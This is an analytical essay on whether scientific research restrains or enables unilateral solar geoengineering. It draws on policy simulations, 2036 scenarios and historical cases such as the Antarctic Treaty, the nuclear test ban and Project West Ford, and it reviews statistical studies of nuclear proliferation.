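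The two teams had the same briefing papers, and Schenuit and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to worldviews and assumptions about world politics. If that is right, shared findings would do little to align governments that disagree about who holds power and how others will use it. But with only two teams, one persuasive member in either could have caused the difference.

The teams came closest to agreeing on monitoring. Lynx needed it to know when to retaliate, and Cougar wanted it as a basis for trust. A capability that suits both suspicious and cooperative governments is more likely to be funded than one that suits only cooperative governments.

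The exercise began after the nine countries had acted, so it could not test whether research had led them to do so. It is more useful as evidence about the penalty a deploying state might face. Neither team's plan relied on punishment alone. Lynx would have rewarded India for leaving the programme, and Cougar would have given all nine countries a say in how much to cool the planet. A government that expected such offers might see a small secret programme as a way to gain influence, which would weaken any deterrent effect of detection. The organisers had the teams criticise each other's plans and test how well they would survive later events, such as extreme weather or hostile reactions from other countries, but did not test whether the plans would tempt others to start spraying.

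### Three simulations without an agreement

In a larger project that followed, Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led three two-day crisis simulations with colleagues from Queen Mary University of London and Imperial College London. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published the results in 2026. ARIA, a British government research agency, paid for the work. The project's official record, the University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*, lists the value of the Leeds part as £462,000 for the year to June 2026.

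ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulations in which players had to negotiate over stratospheric aerosol injection. They could not agree on a framework for governing it in any of the three. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society groups from several countries. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and "red lines" on which it would not give way, in a setting that resembled current tensions between states.

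Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate did. The players had no agreed line between research and deployment, and those representing states kept it that way so they could protect experiments at home from outside control. Other players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and the spread of misinformation made consensus harder. Countries that could not produce, interpret and check evidence for themselves were at a disadvantage throughout.

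These results count against the hope that good research would by itself lead governments to cooperate. Scientists were in the room, but the players often did not listen to them. Mark Symes, who directs ARIA's programme on climate cooling, concluded that "evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement". The players' behaviour over experiments also fits the slippery slope argument, because states defended their research. However, they did so for reasons of sovereignty, and players in a two-day exercise have no careers or factories to protect, so this is not evidence of lock-in.

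Victor and colleagues wanted a sharp line between harmless tests and riskier ones. The simulations suggest that supporters of research have reason to draw that line early, before states have experiments they want to shield. They also suggest that agreeing on it will be hard, because the states with the most advanced programmes gain from leaving it vague.

ARIA also thinks that governments could begin to cooperate by agreeing on common principles for research, building up scientific expertise and improving monitoring. This is a judgement about what might work, since no simulation produced an agreed framework based on these steps. ARIA also funds research on climate cooling, so it has an interest in concluding that governments need more independent research. The judgement is still plausible, because each step commits a state to less than a decision about deployment would. For example, a government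 can share measurements of the stratosphere with a rival while refusing to say whether it would ever spray.

The design of the simulations affects what can be concluded from the failures. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a summary of the method for a British International Studies Association conference, explains that many simulations have fixed rules and reward players for finding the best solution, which for solar geoengineering is usually an effective system of governance. The Leeds team wanted to avoid this, so they left the exercise open-ended, let the players work out their relationships as they went along, and looked for points at which governance might fail. This is a good way to discover obstacles but a poor way to estimate how likely agreement is, so three failures out of three do not mean that real talks would nearly always fail.

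*Who Controls the Climate?* (Kesting and Smolinski, 2026) presents a negotiation exercise in which one side favours technological innovation and the other favours precaution and climate justice. Together they must write a position paper on governing geoengineering. Players who have to produce a joint text will probably find more common ground than players who have red lines and no such duty. An organiser's choice of task can therefore influence how cooperative the players seem, even before they discuss the science.

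The results also partly reflect what the 35 informed players believe about states, because someone playing China or the United States has to guess how that government would behave. Players who already thought that governments put sovereignty first would have acted accordingly. The organisers had views as well. Young co-wrote the essay with Möller that urged scholars to study conflict and competition over solar geoengineering, and they both acknowledge that the same ARIA-funded project paid for part of her research time. This makes the simulations a weaker independent check on the essay, though it does not discredit them.

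Failure to agree is also different from unilateral deployment, because a government can reject a framework to keep its options open and then never spray. And a two-day crisis is too short for the process Victor described, in which years of open research change what governments regard as acceptable. Even if ministers ignore scientists during an emergency, the scientists may have influenced beforehand what the ministers count as one.

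### Scenarios for 2036

The same wider project produced four scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. Trish Lavery's *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) reports that more than 250 policymakers, scientists, civil society representatives and citizens contributed through interviews and workshops. Separately, 22 experts assessed which factors would shape decisions and how those factors depend on one another. All four scenarios are set in 2036 and assume that emissions have stayed close to their current path.

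In one scenario, an international agreement on restraint comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In the third, misinformation threatens a research programme in the Arctic. In the fourth, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the accusation.

The fourth scenario is the most relevant to unilateral action, because it shows how ignorance could be dangerous even if no state intended to spray. A government that cannot check an accusation may prepare its own programme in case the accusation is correct. Better monitoring would help clear an innocent state and expose a guilty one. The third scenario shows that people may not believe published results.

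Lavery concludes from the set that independent monitoring is useful to a country whatever it thinks of solar geoengineering, and that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to prevent deployment or make it possible. As Lavery told ARIA, a country that would never use the technology "might want to know what it means if it's done to you". This is a good reason for vulnerable countries to pay for research into consequences and monitoring, but it gives them no reason to develop aircraft.

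Lavery also reports that climate officials and security officials discuss the technology separately. If people who worry about fairness and future generations stay out of defence and commercial discussions, others will decide how governments think about the technology in those settings. A finding about rainfall could therefore be well known in an environment ministry without influencing the officials who would plan a programme.

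ARIA says the team wrote the scenarios to provoke discussion, and they are not forecasts. They share a project and a funder with the simulations, and in both, politics is more likely than climate science to drive decisions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups, particularly as Lavery's team set out to correct analysis they saw as politically simplistic. But governments have reason to prepare for a situation that people from so many fields found plausible.

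### Attitudes to research and use

Public opinion matters to the argument about legitimacy because a leader who needs voters' consent may look for signs that they would accept deployment. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports on a British public dialogue about research and possible deployment. Participants in a public dialogue, unlike respondents to an opinion poll, learn about the subject and discuss it before giving their views.

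The participants knew very little about solar geoengineering at the start. They focused on its risks, and the range of possible methods also worried them. People who were less convinced of climate change were more likely to have heard of the technology. The discussions did not change everybody's views.

Quick polls about the technology are hard to interpret because few people have heard of it. Someone who first learns of it from the question has no settled opinion, so the answer may depend heavily on the wording. The few who already know about it may be unusual, as they were in Britain. This makes it hard to judge from polls whether research makes the technology respectable, because a change in results over several years could come from publicity or conspiracy theories as easily as from scientific work.

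Support for research is also a poor guide to support for use, because one person may favour a study in the hope that it will rule the method out, while another favours it as a first step towards deployment. To distinguish these views, a survey would have to ask separately about research, joint deployment and deployment by the respondent's own country alone. It could also give a random half of the respondents a summary of the likely side effects, to test whether this information changes what people say they would accept.

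A survey would not show what a government would do. Respondents do not receive intelligence about rivals or have to answer for a failed harvest. Negotiators and scientists know more than the public, but their private opinions may differ from the instructions they would follow. In an authoritarian state, the views that matter might be those of a few people whom no survey will reach. Surveys are most informative about democracies, where they mostly indicate how much resistance a leader would meet after choosing to act.

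### The missing comparison

These designs have different weaknesses. The Bologna students faced small but real financial consequences and were not playing a role, but they knew nothing of diplomacy. The experts understood diplomacy but lost nothing if their imagined country suffered a drought. Students who ignored harm to others were serving their own interests, while experts who put sovereignty first were predicting what somebody else would do. Both groups behaved competitively, which makes it harder to believe that shared knowledge is enough to restrain a state. However, the students had no one to negotiate with, and the experts' instructions gave them reasons to disagree.

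In the games and simulations, no organiser compared players who had research with players who did not. The students all had complete information, Lynx and Cougar received the same papers, and the Leeds simulations were open-ended, with no controlled comparison. These studies therefore show something about how people behave when they have evidence, but not whether they would have behaved better or worse without it.

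Crisis simulations alone could hardly fill the gap. If players deployed alone in half of the simulations without a study of side effects and a quarter of those with one, the effect would be very large. Even then, researchers would need nearly 60 simulations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. At two days each, that is about 230 days of play. Researchers could run that many groups through a laboratory game with uncertain side effects in a few weeks. They could then use simulations to find out why players ignored the study or acted on it, a purpose for which simulations would be more useful.

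## Past experiments on shared environments

Since the 1950s, scientists have studied or altered Antarctica, the atmosphere, near-Earth space and the ocean, all of which many countries share. These cases show what governments did when territory, weapons or prestige was at stake, though they don't offer a controlled comparison either. In each case it helps to know what the scientists studied, who knew about it, what states then did, and whether the research was the reason.

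Horton and colleagues use three of these cases to test their claim that superpower agreement decides what happens to shared environments, but they do not ask whether research made a difference. On their account, Antarctic science went ahead because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, and nuclear testing in the atmosphere stopped because both came to oppose it. A dispute over experiments in space was never clearly resolved because the two disagreed. If they are right, research could still have mattered by changing what the superpowers wanted or who else had a say.

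### Antarctica

During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, twelve countries ran a joint research programme in Antarctica. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent. In 1959 the twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty, which set the claims aside, banned military activity and nuclear tests, and committed them to share data and exchange staff. This looks like what Victor hoped would happen in solar geoengineering, where scientists would cooperate first and binding rules would follow.

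The archives suggest there was less goodwill. According to *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008), the Soviet government told the United States and six other governments in 1950 that it had a right to join any political discussion of Antarctica's future. The Soviet Union had a whaling fleet in the Southern Ocean but no station on the continent, and Washington wanted to prevent it from getting one. When Soviet scientists said in 1954 that they hoped to send an expedition, the Eisenhower administration set up a working group to look for ways to keep them out.

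Lloyd Berkner, the American vice-president of the committee running the International Geophysical Year, tried to fill the gaps in the Antarctic network before the Soviets could offer to. He asked for a planning meeting in Paris and wanted only the eight national committees that had already announced Antarctic plans to be invited. Georges Laclavère, general secretary of the international union for geophysics, had to send the invitations, but he was away. When he returned, he sent the papers to the Soviets too, because their academy had recently joined his union. The American delegation pledged two extra stations, one on a coast the Soviets had asked for. Vladimir Belousov, the Soviet delegate, arrived on the third day after trouble with his visa, argued for the coastal site and reluctantly accepted others in the interior. Bulkeley judges that the policy of excluding the Soviets was unworkable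 from then on.

Research helped decide which states' consent the Antarctic Treaty needed. Both superpowers accepted the treaty because each wanted to keep the other's forces out of Antarctica, but that shared interest does not explain why Soviet consent was needed when the Soviet Union had done little there before 1956. A superpower might have forced its way in by other means, but five years after the 1950 note the United States was still trying to exclude the Soviet Union.

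The Antarctic Treaty continued to make influence depend on research. Another 46 countries have joined since 1959, and Horton and colleagues report that 17 of them have gained the right to take part in decisions by doing substantial research in Antarctica. A similar rule for solar geoengineering would give governments a reason to start research programmes even if they never wanted to use the technology. The rule would do little harm if studies of rainfall qualified, but it would give more countries the ability to act alone if only aircraft and outdoor tests did.

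Scientific cooperation also served other purposes. Beck quotes an American document that calls science "the shield" behind which other activities in Antarctica took place. *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* finds that political leaders and polar scientists did not necessarily want the same things. Friendly relations between scientists were therefore a poor guide to their governments' intentions. Laclavère's letter is a better example of scientists' contacts making a difference, but Berkner was using the same contacts to try to keep the Soviets out.

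Historians also disagree about how far the superpowers led the negotiations. *Cold Calculations*, an article on the treaty's ban on nuclear explosions, rejects the view that they were benign, cooperative leaders on the issue, and praises work that gives more credit to countries in the Southern Hemisphere. Superpower leadership explains the bargain over territory better than it explains the nuclear ban. Chile first proposed the formula for setting territorial claims aside, but Chile, Argentina and Australia resisted it in 1959. They gave way after the Soviet Union tacitly accepted it and the United States publicly pressed them to agree.

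### Atmospheric nuclear tests

Nuclear tests differed from Antarctica in that scientists had a harm to measure, and that harm was the central issue. An explosion in the open air throws up radioactive material that winds carry across borders and that eventually comes down as fallout. Toshihiro Higuchi's *Political Fallout* argues that people came to see fallout as unacceptable through a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the science was, how much risk to tolerate and what governments should do. New Books Network's summary of the book adds that governments, especially the nuclear powers, often suppressed what scientists had learned.

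Some findings reached the public anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* says that evidence of fallout in places such as St. Louis, more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site, turned the public against testing and ultimately convinced leaders to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The organisation campaigns on nuclear weapons, so it has some interest in crediting science and advocacy.

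The timing suggests that fallout research had a weaker effect. Barentine (2025) recounts in *'Setting Fire to the Last Forest'* that the Soviet Union ended a voluntary pause in atmospheric testing in August 1961, and that the United States quickly planned high-altitude tests in response. Scientists had already been studying fallout for years. One of the American tests, in July 1962, damaged or disabled a third of the active communications satellites in orbit. The two countries agreed to limit testing only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

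The treaty's founders also gave up little by signing it. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Underground testing was harder, and only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the means to do it. Horton and colleagues think all three hoped the treaty would keep other countries from acquiring the bomb. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, says Washington's early aims included limiting Soviet nuclear advances as well as reducing the danger of fallout.

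Superpower interests explain why governments were willing to sign the treaty, and fallout research helps explain why it banned some nuclear tests and allowed others. Governments that cared only about military advantage would have had less reason to single out the tests that spread the most radioactive material. But allowing underground tests also suited the three countries that could conduct them, so it is hard to say how much the research influenced which tests were banned.

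Monitoring made the ban more credible. Countries could detect an atmospheric test by sampling the air, and the United States expanded its worldwide sensor network after 1963 to catch violations. The network detected China's first test in October 1964, according to the National Security Archive. But detection did not always bring a penalty. Underground explosions sometimes leaked, and an American one in December 1970 sent radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air. American officials also identified Soviet "technical violations". The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which both governments kept quiet in public. Under the simple decision rule, the chance of identification was high but the penalty was close to zero.

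France and China never joined the treaty. France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, after years of protest and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980. Horton and colleagues treat this as a success for a norm that the superpowers had set up, but it came slowly. France held out for eleven years after the treaty and China for seventeen, though both were much weaker than either superpower. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that Washington and Beijing could together stop India from spraying, although India might be easier to pressure over spraying than a nuclear power was over its weapons.

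A secret programme gave France American technology to help it switch from atmospheric to underground nuclear testing, and circumstantial evidence suggests that China received some too. But lack of knowledge cannot have been China's only obstacle, because the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* dates China's first underground test to September 1969, eleven years before it stopped testing in the air.

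In this case, capability research reduced the harm by giving states another way to get what they wanted. Solar geoengineering has no close substitute. Barrett suggests offering a state that is considering deployment help with adapting to climate change, but this help would only protect people from some of the heat, not cool the climate.

### Project West Ford

Of the five cases, Project West Ford most resembles a field test of solar geoengineering. It was a small experiment that its organisers announced in advance, and many critics worried more about what might follow than about the test itself.

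In 1958 the US military feared that nuclear explosions at high altitude would cut off long-distance radio. Engineers working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper wires into orbit about 3,600 km up and bounce microwave signals off them. The Air Force agreed to pay for the project. Astronomers feared that the belt of wires would brighten the night sky and interfere with radio telescopes.

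The project began in secret, but its managers asked the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1960 a committee of the Board recommended stopping the project because it feared that a successful test would lead both superpowers to build larger belts. Two months later the committee changed its mind. Barentine reports that Berkner, by then the Board's chairman, had put pressure on individual members. Berkner believed the Air Force would go ahead with the launch regardless of their advice, and that astronomers would have more control over the test if they cooperated.

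The astronomers had a version of the slippery slope debate. John Findlay, who chaired a later committee on the project, recalled them asking whether to oppose a first experiment that seemed harmless or let it go ahead and measure the effects. The second view won, "but only as a majority view".

Findlay's committee then published four papers on the likely effects, and the Board sent reprints to 1,100 members of the International Astronomical Union, 800 of them outside the United States. Even so, the astronomer William Liller complained that he could not check the predicted density of the needles, because details of the orbit and the dispenser were still classified. An editor at *Science*, Joseph Turner, pointed out that if the government had kept the experiment secret, probably nobody would have detected it. The government had exploded nuclear weapons in space in 1958 without public notice.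 Announcing West Ford led to protests that it could probably have avoided by saying nothing, which gave it little incentive to be open.

Research did change how the experiment went ahead. In 1961 the Air Force changed its rocket plans and proposed a new orbit in which the needles might have stayed up for more than 20 years. Findlay's committee urged it to wait for a rocket that could reach an orbit from which the needles would fall much sooner, and the launch slipped from May to October. In August the White House promised not to plan further launches until scientists at home and abroad had analysed the results, and to make any later launch depend on safeguards. These conditions are close to the checkpoints Callies proposes for solar geoengineering.

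The first launch failed because the needles did not disperse. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* accused the United States of dirtying space. At the United Nations in 1962, the Soviet Union in effect proposed giving other states a veto over experiments in space. The United States refused. It said in a position paper that having to consult other countries and get their approval would place "presently unacceptable limits on our freedom of action". In July the Soviets threatened to destroy any second experiment by launching needles in the opposite direction.

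The Americans went ahead in May 1963, and the Soviets sent a letter of complaint. Horton and colleagues infer that Washington had not believed the threat. This bears on proposals to deter solar geoengineering with countermeasures. In the model by Heyen and colleagues, each state knows that the other's countermeasure would work, but in 1962 the Soviets had not shown that theirs would. Research on countermeasures could make a future threat more believable while also raising the suspicion McLaren warns about.

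The second Project West Ford launch worked, though only 15–40% of the needles separated properly. Astronomers last firmly detected the belt with optical telescopes on 18 May 1963, when it was about 1.6% as bright as the night sky. *Project West Ford* (Physics Today, 1964) reported that the Space Science Board had concluded that the belt did not interfere with optical or radio astronomy. The measurements broadly matched the predictions.

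The United States built no further belts, even though the project now had a military sponsor, a working technology and favorable findings about side effects, because there was a better alternative. MacLellan, a former assistant director of the laboratory that ran the project, explains that the future lay in satellites that could receive and retransmit signals. Without such satellites, the astronomers' fear might have come true. Allan Sandage and Charles Kowal, who had measured the belt, estimated that one with a hundred times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural night sky.

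Some of the scientists involved cared most about the precedent. The physicist Edward Purcell, who served on a presidential advisory panel, thought the open review beforehand would prove the most important result. He warned that if no weighing of risks could ever justify an irreversible act, "responsible action is simply blocked, while irresponsible action remains unchecked". Victor and his co-authors made almost the same argument against a taboo on geoengineering nearly fifty years later. Bernard Lovell, a British radio astronomer, thought the real damage was the precedent of a government acting without international agreement or safeguards.

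The dispute led to a consultation rule in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A state must consult others before any activity in space that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with theirs, and a state that fears such interference may request consultation. The rule gives no state a veto. Listner traces it to West Ford in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* and finds that no state has ever formally invoked it, although the threshold for doing so is very low.

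Listner's main example is China's anti-satellite test in January 2007. Western intelligence agencies probably knew it was coming, but no government asked for consultation beforehand. Japan asked for confirmation only afterwards. China said it had alerted the United States, Japan and others, but it did not formally invoke the consultation rule. Listner suspects that states avoid the rule to protect secrets. Offering to consult reveals something about a government's own programme, and asking for consultation may reveal what its spies have found out.

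West Ford therefore gives mixed support to the idea that open research builds norms. The controversy produced a binding duty to consult, which solar geoengineering lacks, but governments have ignored it whenever national security was involved. The duty is weak because the superpowers disagreed, but it exists partly because astronomers' objections made the experiment controversial before either government had proposed a rule. A similar duty for solar geoengineering would probably work for university experiments but fail for a military programme.

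### Weather modification

Civilian scientists developed cloud seeding before the US military used it in war. In 1946, researchers at General Electric found that dry ice could turn the water droplets in a cold cloud into ice crystals, which might fall as snow or rain. Governments and farmers soon tried to use the method against drought. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and make supply routes impassable.

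Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of research leading to unilateral use. The seeding would have been impossible without the earlier work, much of which had peaceful aims. But the government's motive came from the war, and in peacetime it might have left the method to farmers. The case supports a limited version of the slippery slope argument, in which civilian research gives a government an option that it uses when its circumstances change.

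Monitoring did not stop the programme. People under the seeded clouds could not easily tell extra rain from a wet season, and the operation became public mainly through American journalists and Congress. An authoritarian government might have kept it secret for much longer.

Concern about the operation was one of the main reasons for the 1977 convention on environmental modification, according to Martin and Moore. The convention bans military or other hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to harm another party. The United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts in 1975, so the case fits the superpower explanation well. Both probably gave up little, since neither had shown that it could control the weather reliably enough to be of much use in war. Research may have made the ban easier to accept by failing to produce a good weapon.

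Martin and Moore doubt that the convention would apply to a programme meant to cool the climate. Stratospheric aerosol injection would count as environmental modification, and a state that suffered a drought might well call it hostile. But the convention seems to require that the user intend the harm, and a state trying to lower temperatures could say that any harm was incidental. Even reckless disregard for other countries might not meet that requirement.

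The negotiators restricted activities by purpose and left research and peaceful use unrestricted. This suited countries with cloud-seeding programmes, but inspectors can measure how much material an aircraft carries far more easily than they can establish why it is flying. A government that wanted solar geoengineering for leverage could call it climate policy and use the same aircraft.

### Ocean iron fertilization

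Algae in parts of the open ocean grow slowly because they lack iron. In 1988 the science writer John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed adding iron to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and Martin reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would give him an ice age. The algae would take up carbon dioxide as they grew, and when they died, some of the carbon would sink and stay in the deep ocean for centuries.

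Bodansky and Parker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, argue that field trials of ocean iron fertilization made its use less likely, although opponents had called the trials the first step on a slippery slope. More than a dozen trials cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Major policy reports became less favourable, and policymakers and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon dioxide. In one study, fewer than 10% of experts who wanted a mixture of removal methods would have included iron fertilization.

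Bodansky and Parker argue that if opponents had confined the research to laboratories, nobody would have tested the early claims, and desperate states might later have tried the method on a large scale, believing it was safe and effective.

The ocean fertilization case is good evidence that field research need not create enthusiasm. It is weaker evidence that research restrains a state from acting alone, because no state was close to doing so. A country that fertilized the ocean would pay the whole cost and share a slow, uncertain benefit with everyone else, so each government had reason to leave it to others. Stratospheric aerosol injection is cheap enough and cools fast enough to create the free-driver problem, in which one state has reason to act alone even if others object.

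The discouraging findings about ocean iron fertilization were also mainly that it might not work, which even a selfish government would take seriously. Volcanic eruptions have already shown that sulfur particles cool the planet, so the remaining doubts about stratospheric aerosol injection are largely about side effects, many of which would fall on other countries. Scientists can also answer the main question about iron at a smaller scale, by fertilizing a patch of ocean and measuring how much plankton grows and sinks. But a small release of particles cannot show what decades of spraying would do to the monsoon.

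The findings did not stop the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company backed by a Haida village in British Columbia, from releasing about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada's west coast in July 2012. It hoped to feed plankton, revive the salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Most of the trials were over by then, and in 2008 the parties to the main treaties on dumping at sea had agreed, in a non-binding resolution, that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead.

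Doubts about carbon storage gave the group little reason to stop if it mainly wanted salmon. A study can discourage people only from using a technology for the purpose the study tests. Research showing that solar geoengineering would do little for a country's harvests might not influence a leader who wanted prestige. The group's release was tiny, though, compared with what changing the climate would require.

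### Harm, detection and agreement

Three conditions could explain when states held back: whether scientists could measure the harm, whether other countries could detect a breach, and whether the great powers agreed.

| Case | Could scientists measure the harm? | Could others detect a breach? | Did the superpowers agree? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Not the issue | Yes, by inspection | Yes, by 1959 | Demilitarised continent, shared science |
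| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1963 | Tests moved underground, France and China last |
| Project West Ford | Yes, and they found none | Probably not, if secret | No | Second launch, then a better technology |
| Weather modification | With difficulty | With difficulty | Yes, by 1975 | Ban on hostile use only |
| Ocean iron fertilization | Partly | Partly | No real dispute | Less official interest, one private release |

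Only the nuclear tests met all three conditions, and more states gave up a regular practice in that case than in any other. It is unclear from these cases which condition mattered most for nuclear testing. Even meeting all three did not guarantee quick results, since France and China faced the same evidence and sensors as everyone else and kept testing for years.

The superpowers seem to have agreed most easily when they had little to give up. They could still test nuclear weapons underground, and neither had a reliable weather weapon. Research contributed to both agreements, by developing underground testing as an alternative and by failing to produce a very useful weather weapon. It also influenced how states acted more than whether they acted. The astronomers obtained a shorter-lived belt and a review before any more launches, but they could not have stopped the experiment.

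A large stratospheric programme would meet one of the conditions, because other countries would notice hundreds of aircraft. Harm would be much harder to establish than it was with fallout, because droughts have no equivalent of its radioactive signature. As for agreement, Horton and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China has an official position on solar geoengineering, and that policymakers in both countries appear to know little about it. Research may have more influence now than it will once either government has a programme to defend. By 1954, for example, the US government already wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica, and it saw a threat in the news that Soviet scientists hoped to send an expedition there.

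## Nuclear research and the decision to build or use the bomb

The five past experiments are too few for statistical analysis, but dozens of countries have had nuclear reactors since the 1950s, and ten have built nuclear weapons. Researchers have used this record to study whether civilian nuclear work leads states to build the bomb. Building a bomb without using it falls short of unilateral action, much like building a fleet of spraying aircraft and keeping it on the ground.

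The statistical studies measure reactors, agreements and equipment, so they are mostly about capability research. The Second World War and the 1980s provide better evidence about the effects of secrecy and of research into harm.

### Counting countries and years

The usual unit in these studies is the country-year, so India in 1964 is one observation and India in 1965 is another. For each one, researchers record whether the country had a reactor or foreign help, and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses 6,198 country-years from 1954 to 2000. The table gives its simplest comparisons, with the number of programmes calculated from its percentages.

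| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than other countries. If reactors under construction also count, countries with reactors started programmes two and a half times as often as those without, but that comparison is based on 4 programmes in one group and 11 in the other. If reactors made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

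Raw rates can also mislead, because countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial. Researchers therefore use regression models that account for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. Some estimate a hazard, the chance that a state takes a particular step in a given year if it has not already done so.

### Conflicting findings

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

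An earlier version of the analysis, in Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that each extra agreement raised the hazard of starting a programme by 11% and of acquiring a bomb by 12%. Argentina had 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when, by the dissertation's dating, it began its military programme. Because the increases compound, the eight extra agreements imply a hazard of starting a programme about 130% higher. Fuhrmann gives 88% because he adds the increases instead. His explanation resembles lock-in: he argues that peaceful help creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of experts, which make leaders more willing to explore weapons.

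The estimate is fragile. Without control variables, each agreement raises the hazard of starting a weapons programme by less than 2%. The 11% figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although a different list of weapons programmes gives a similar figure that is significant at the usual 5% level.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. It covers bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). In data covering 156 countries and 5,901 country-years, sensitive assistance raised the hazard of acquiring a bomb by 711%, to about eight times its previous level. His published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 times, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

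Israel built the bomb with sensitive assistance from France. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, supplied a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Iraq, which had much less help, tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed at most of them. But only three of the nine countries that acquired the bomb by 2000 had received sensitive assistance, and eight of the twelve recipients that Kroenig lists have never built one.

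Miller reports that Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) linked weapons programmes to technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is uncomfortable because the IAEA also inspects civilian sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

In seven of Miller's nine models, countries with nuclear energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically significant at the 5% level. Energy programmes made little difference to whether countries that sought the bomb acquired it. Four of the nine with a programme did, compared with three of the eight without one.

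| What the country had or received | What it then did | Estimated change in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| One more peaceful cooperation agreement | Started a weapons programme | 11% higher |
| One more peaceful cooperation agreement | Acquired a bomb | 12% higher |
| Sensitive assistance | Acquired a bomb | 711% higher |
| A power reactor, operating or under construction | Started a weapons programme | 40% higher odds, not statistically significant |

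The last row comes from a model that controls for wealth and industry. The data include only 15 new weapons programmes, so Miller cannot rule out a moderate effect. He acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because their definitions differ. Miller leaves out research reactors and notes that more than twenty countries signed nuclear power agreements without starting to build a power reactor. Kroenig excludes both research and power reactors. Training and research reactors may therefore raise the risk somewhat, enrichment and reprocessing plants a great deal, and power stations little.

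Reverse causation is a bigger problem, since Fuhrmann himself found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting weapons programmes. Miller tries to address this by comparing each country's reactors with its decisions a year later, but a leader might sign agreements for a decade with a bomb in mind.

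Kroenig matched recipients of sensitive nuclear assistance with similar countries that had received none, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. Matching can account for differences in wealth and rivalry but not in secret ambitions. A more persuasive check covers only the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, where sensitive assistance still raised the hazard of acquiring a bomb by 338%. Since all 18 wanted the bomb, a simple difference in ambition is less likely to explain this result, although suppliers may have picked the countries with the best prospects.

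The effect may also reflect national strength. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, re-examined the question with a broader index of national capability and found that assistance then had little effect. The history of Israel's programme strongly suggests that French help mattered, but the average effect across all recipients is much less certain than the 711% figure makes it seem.

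Cooperation can also bring inspections and the threat of sanctions. Miller looked at 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. The assessments underestimated 15% of programmes in countries with power reactors built or under construction, and 52% in countries without them. Assessments of the first group were no more accurate overall, because they overestimated 48% of programmes, compared with 15% in the second group. Countries with energy programmes also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 9% for the others.

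Civilian nuclear technology can become a restraint on building weapons, as it did in Sweden. In the late 1940s the Swedish government designed a nuclear energy programme that would produce plutonium for weapons as a side effect. By the 1960s its engineers had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the fuel would have to come from the United States and would be subject to American inspections. Taiwan also depended on American-controlled fuel for its power stations, and most officials at one meeting in 1977 said that it therefore had to accept American demands.

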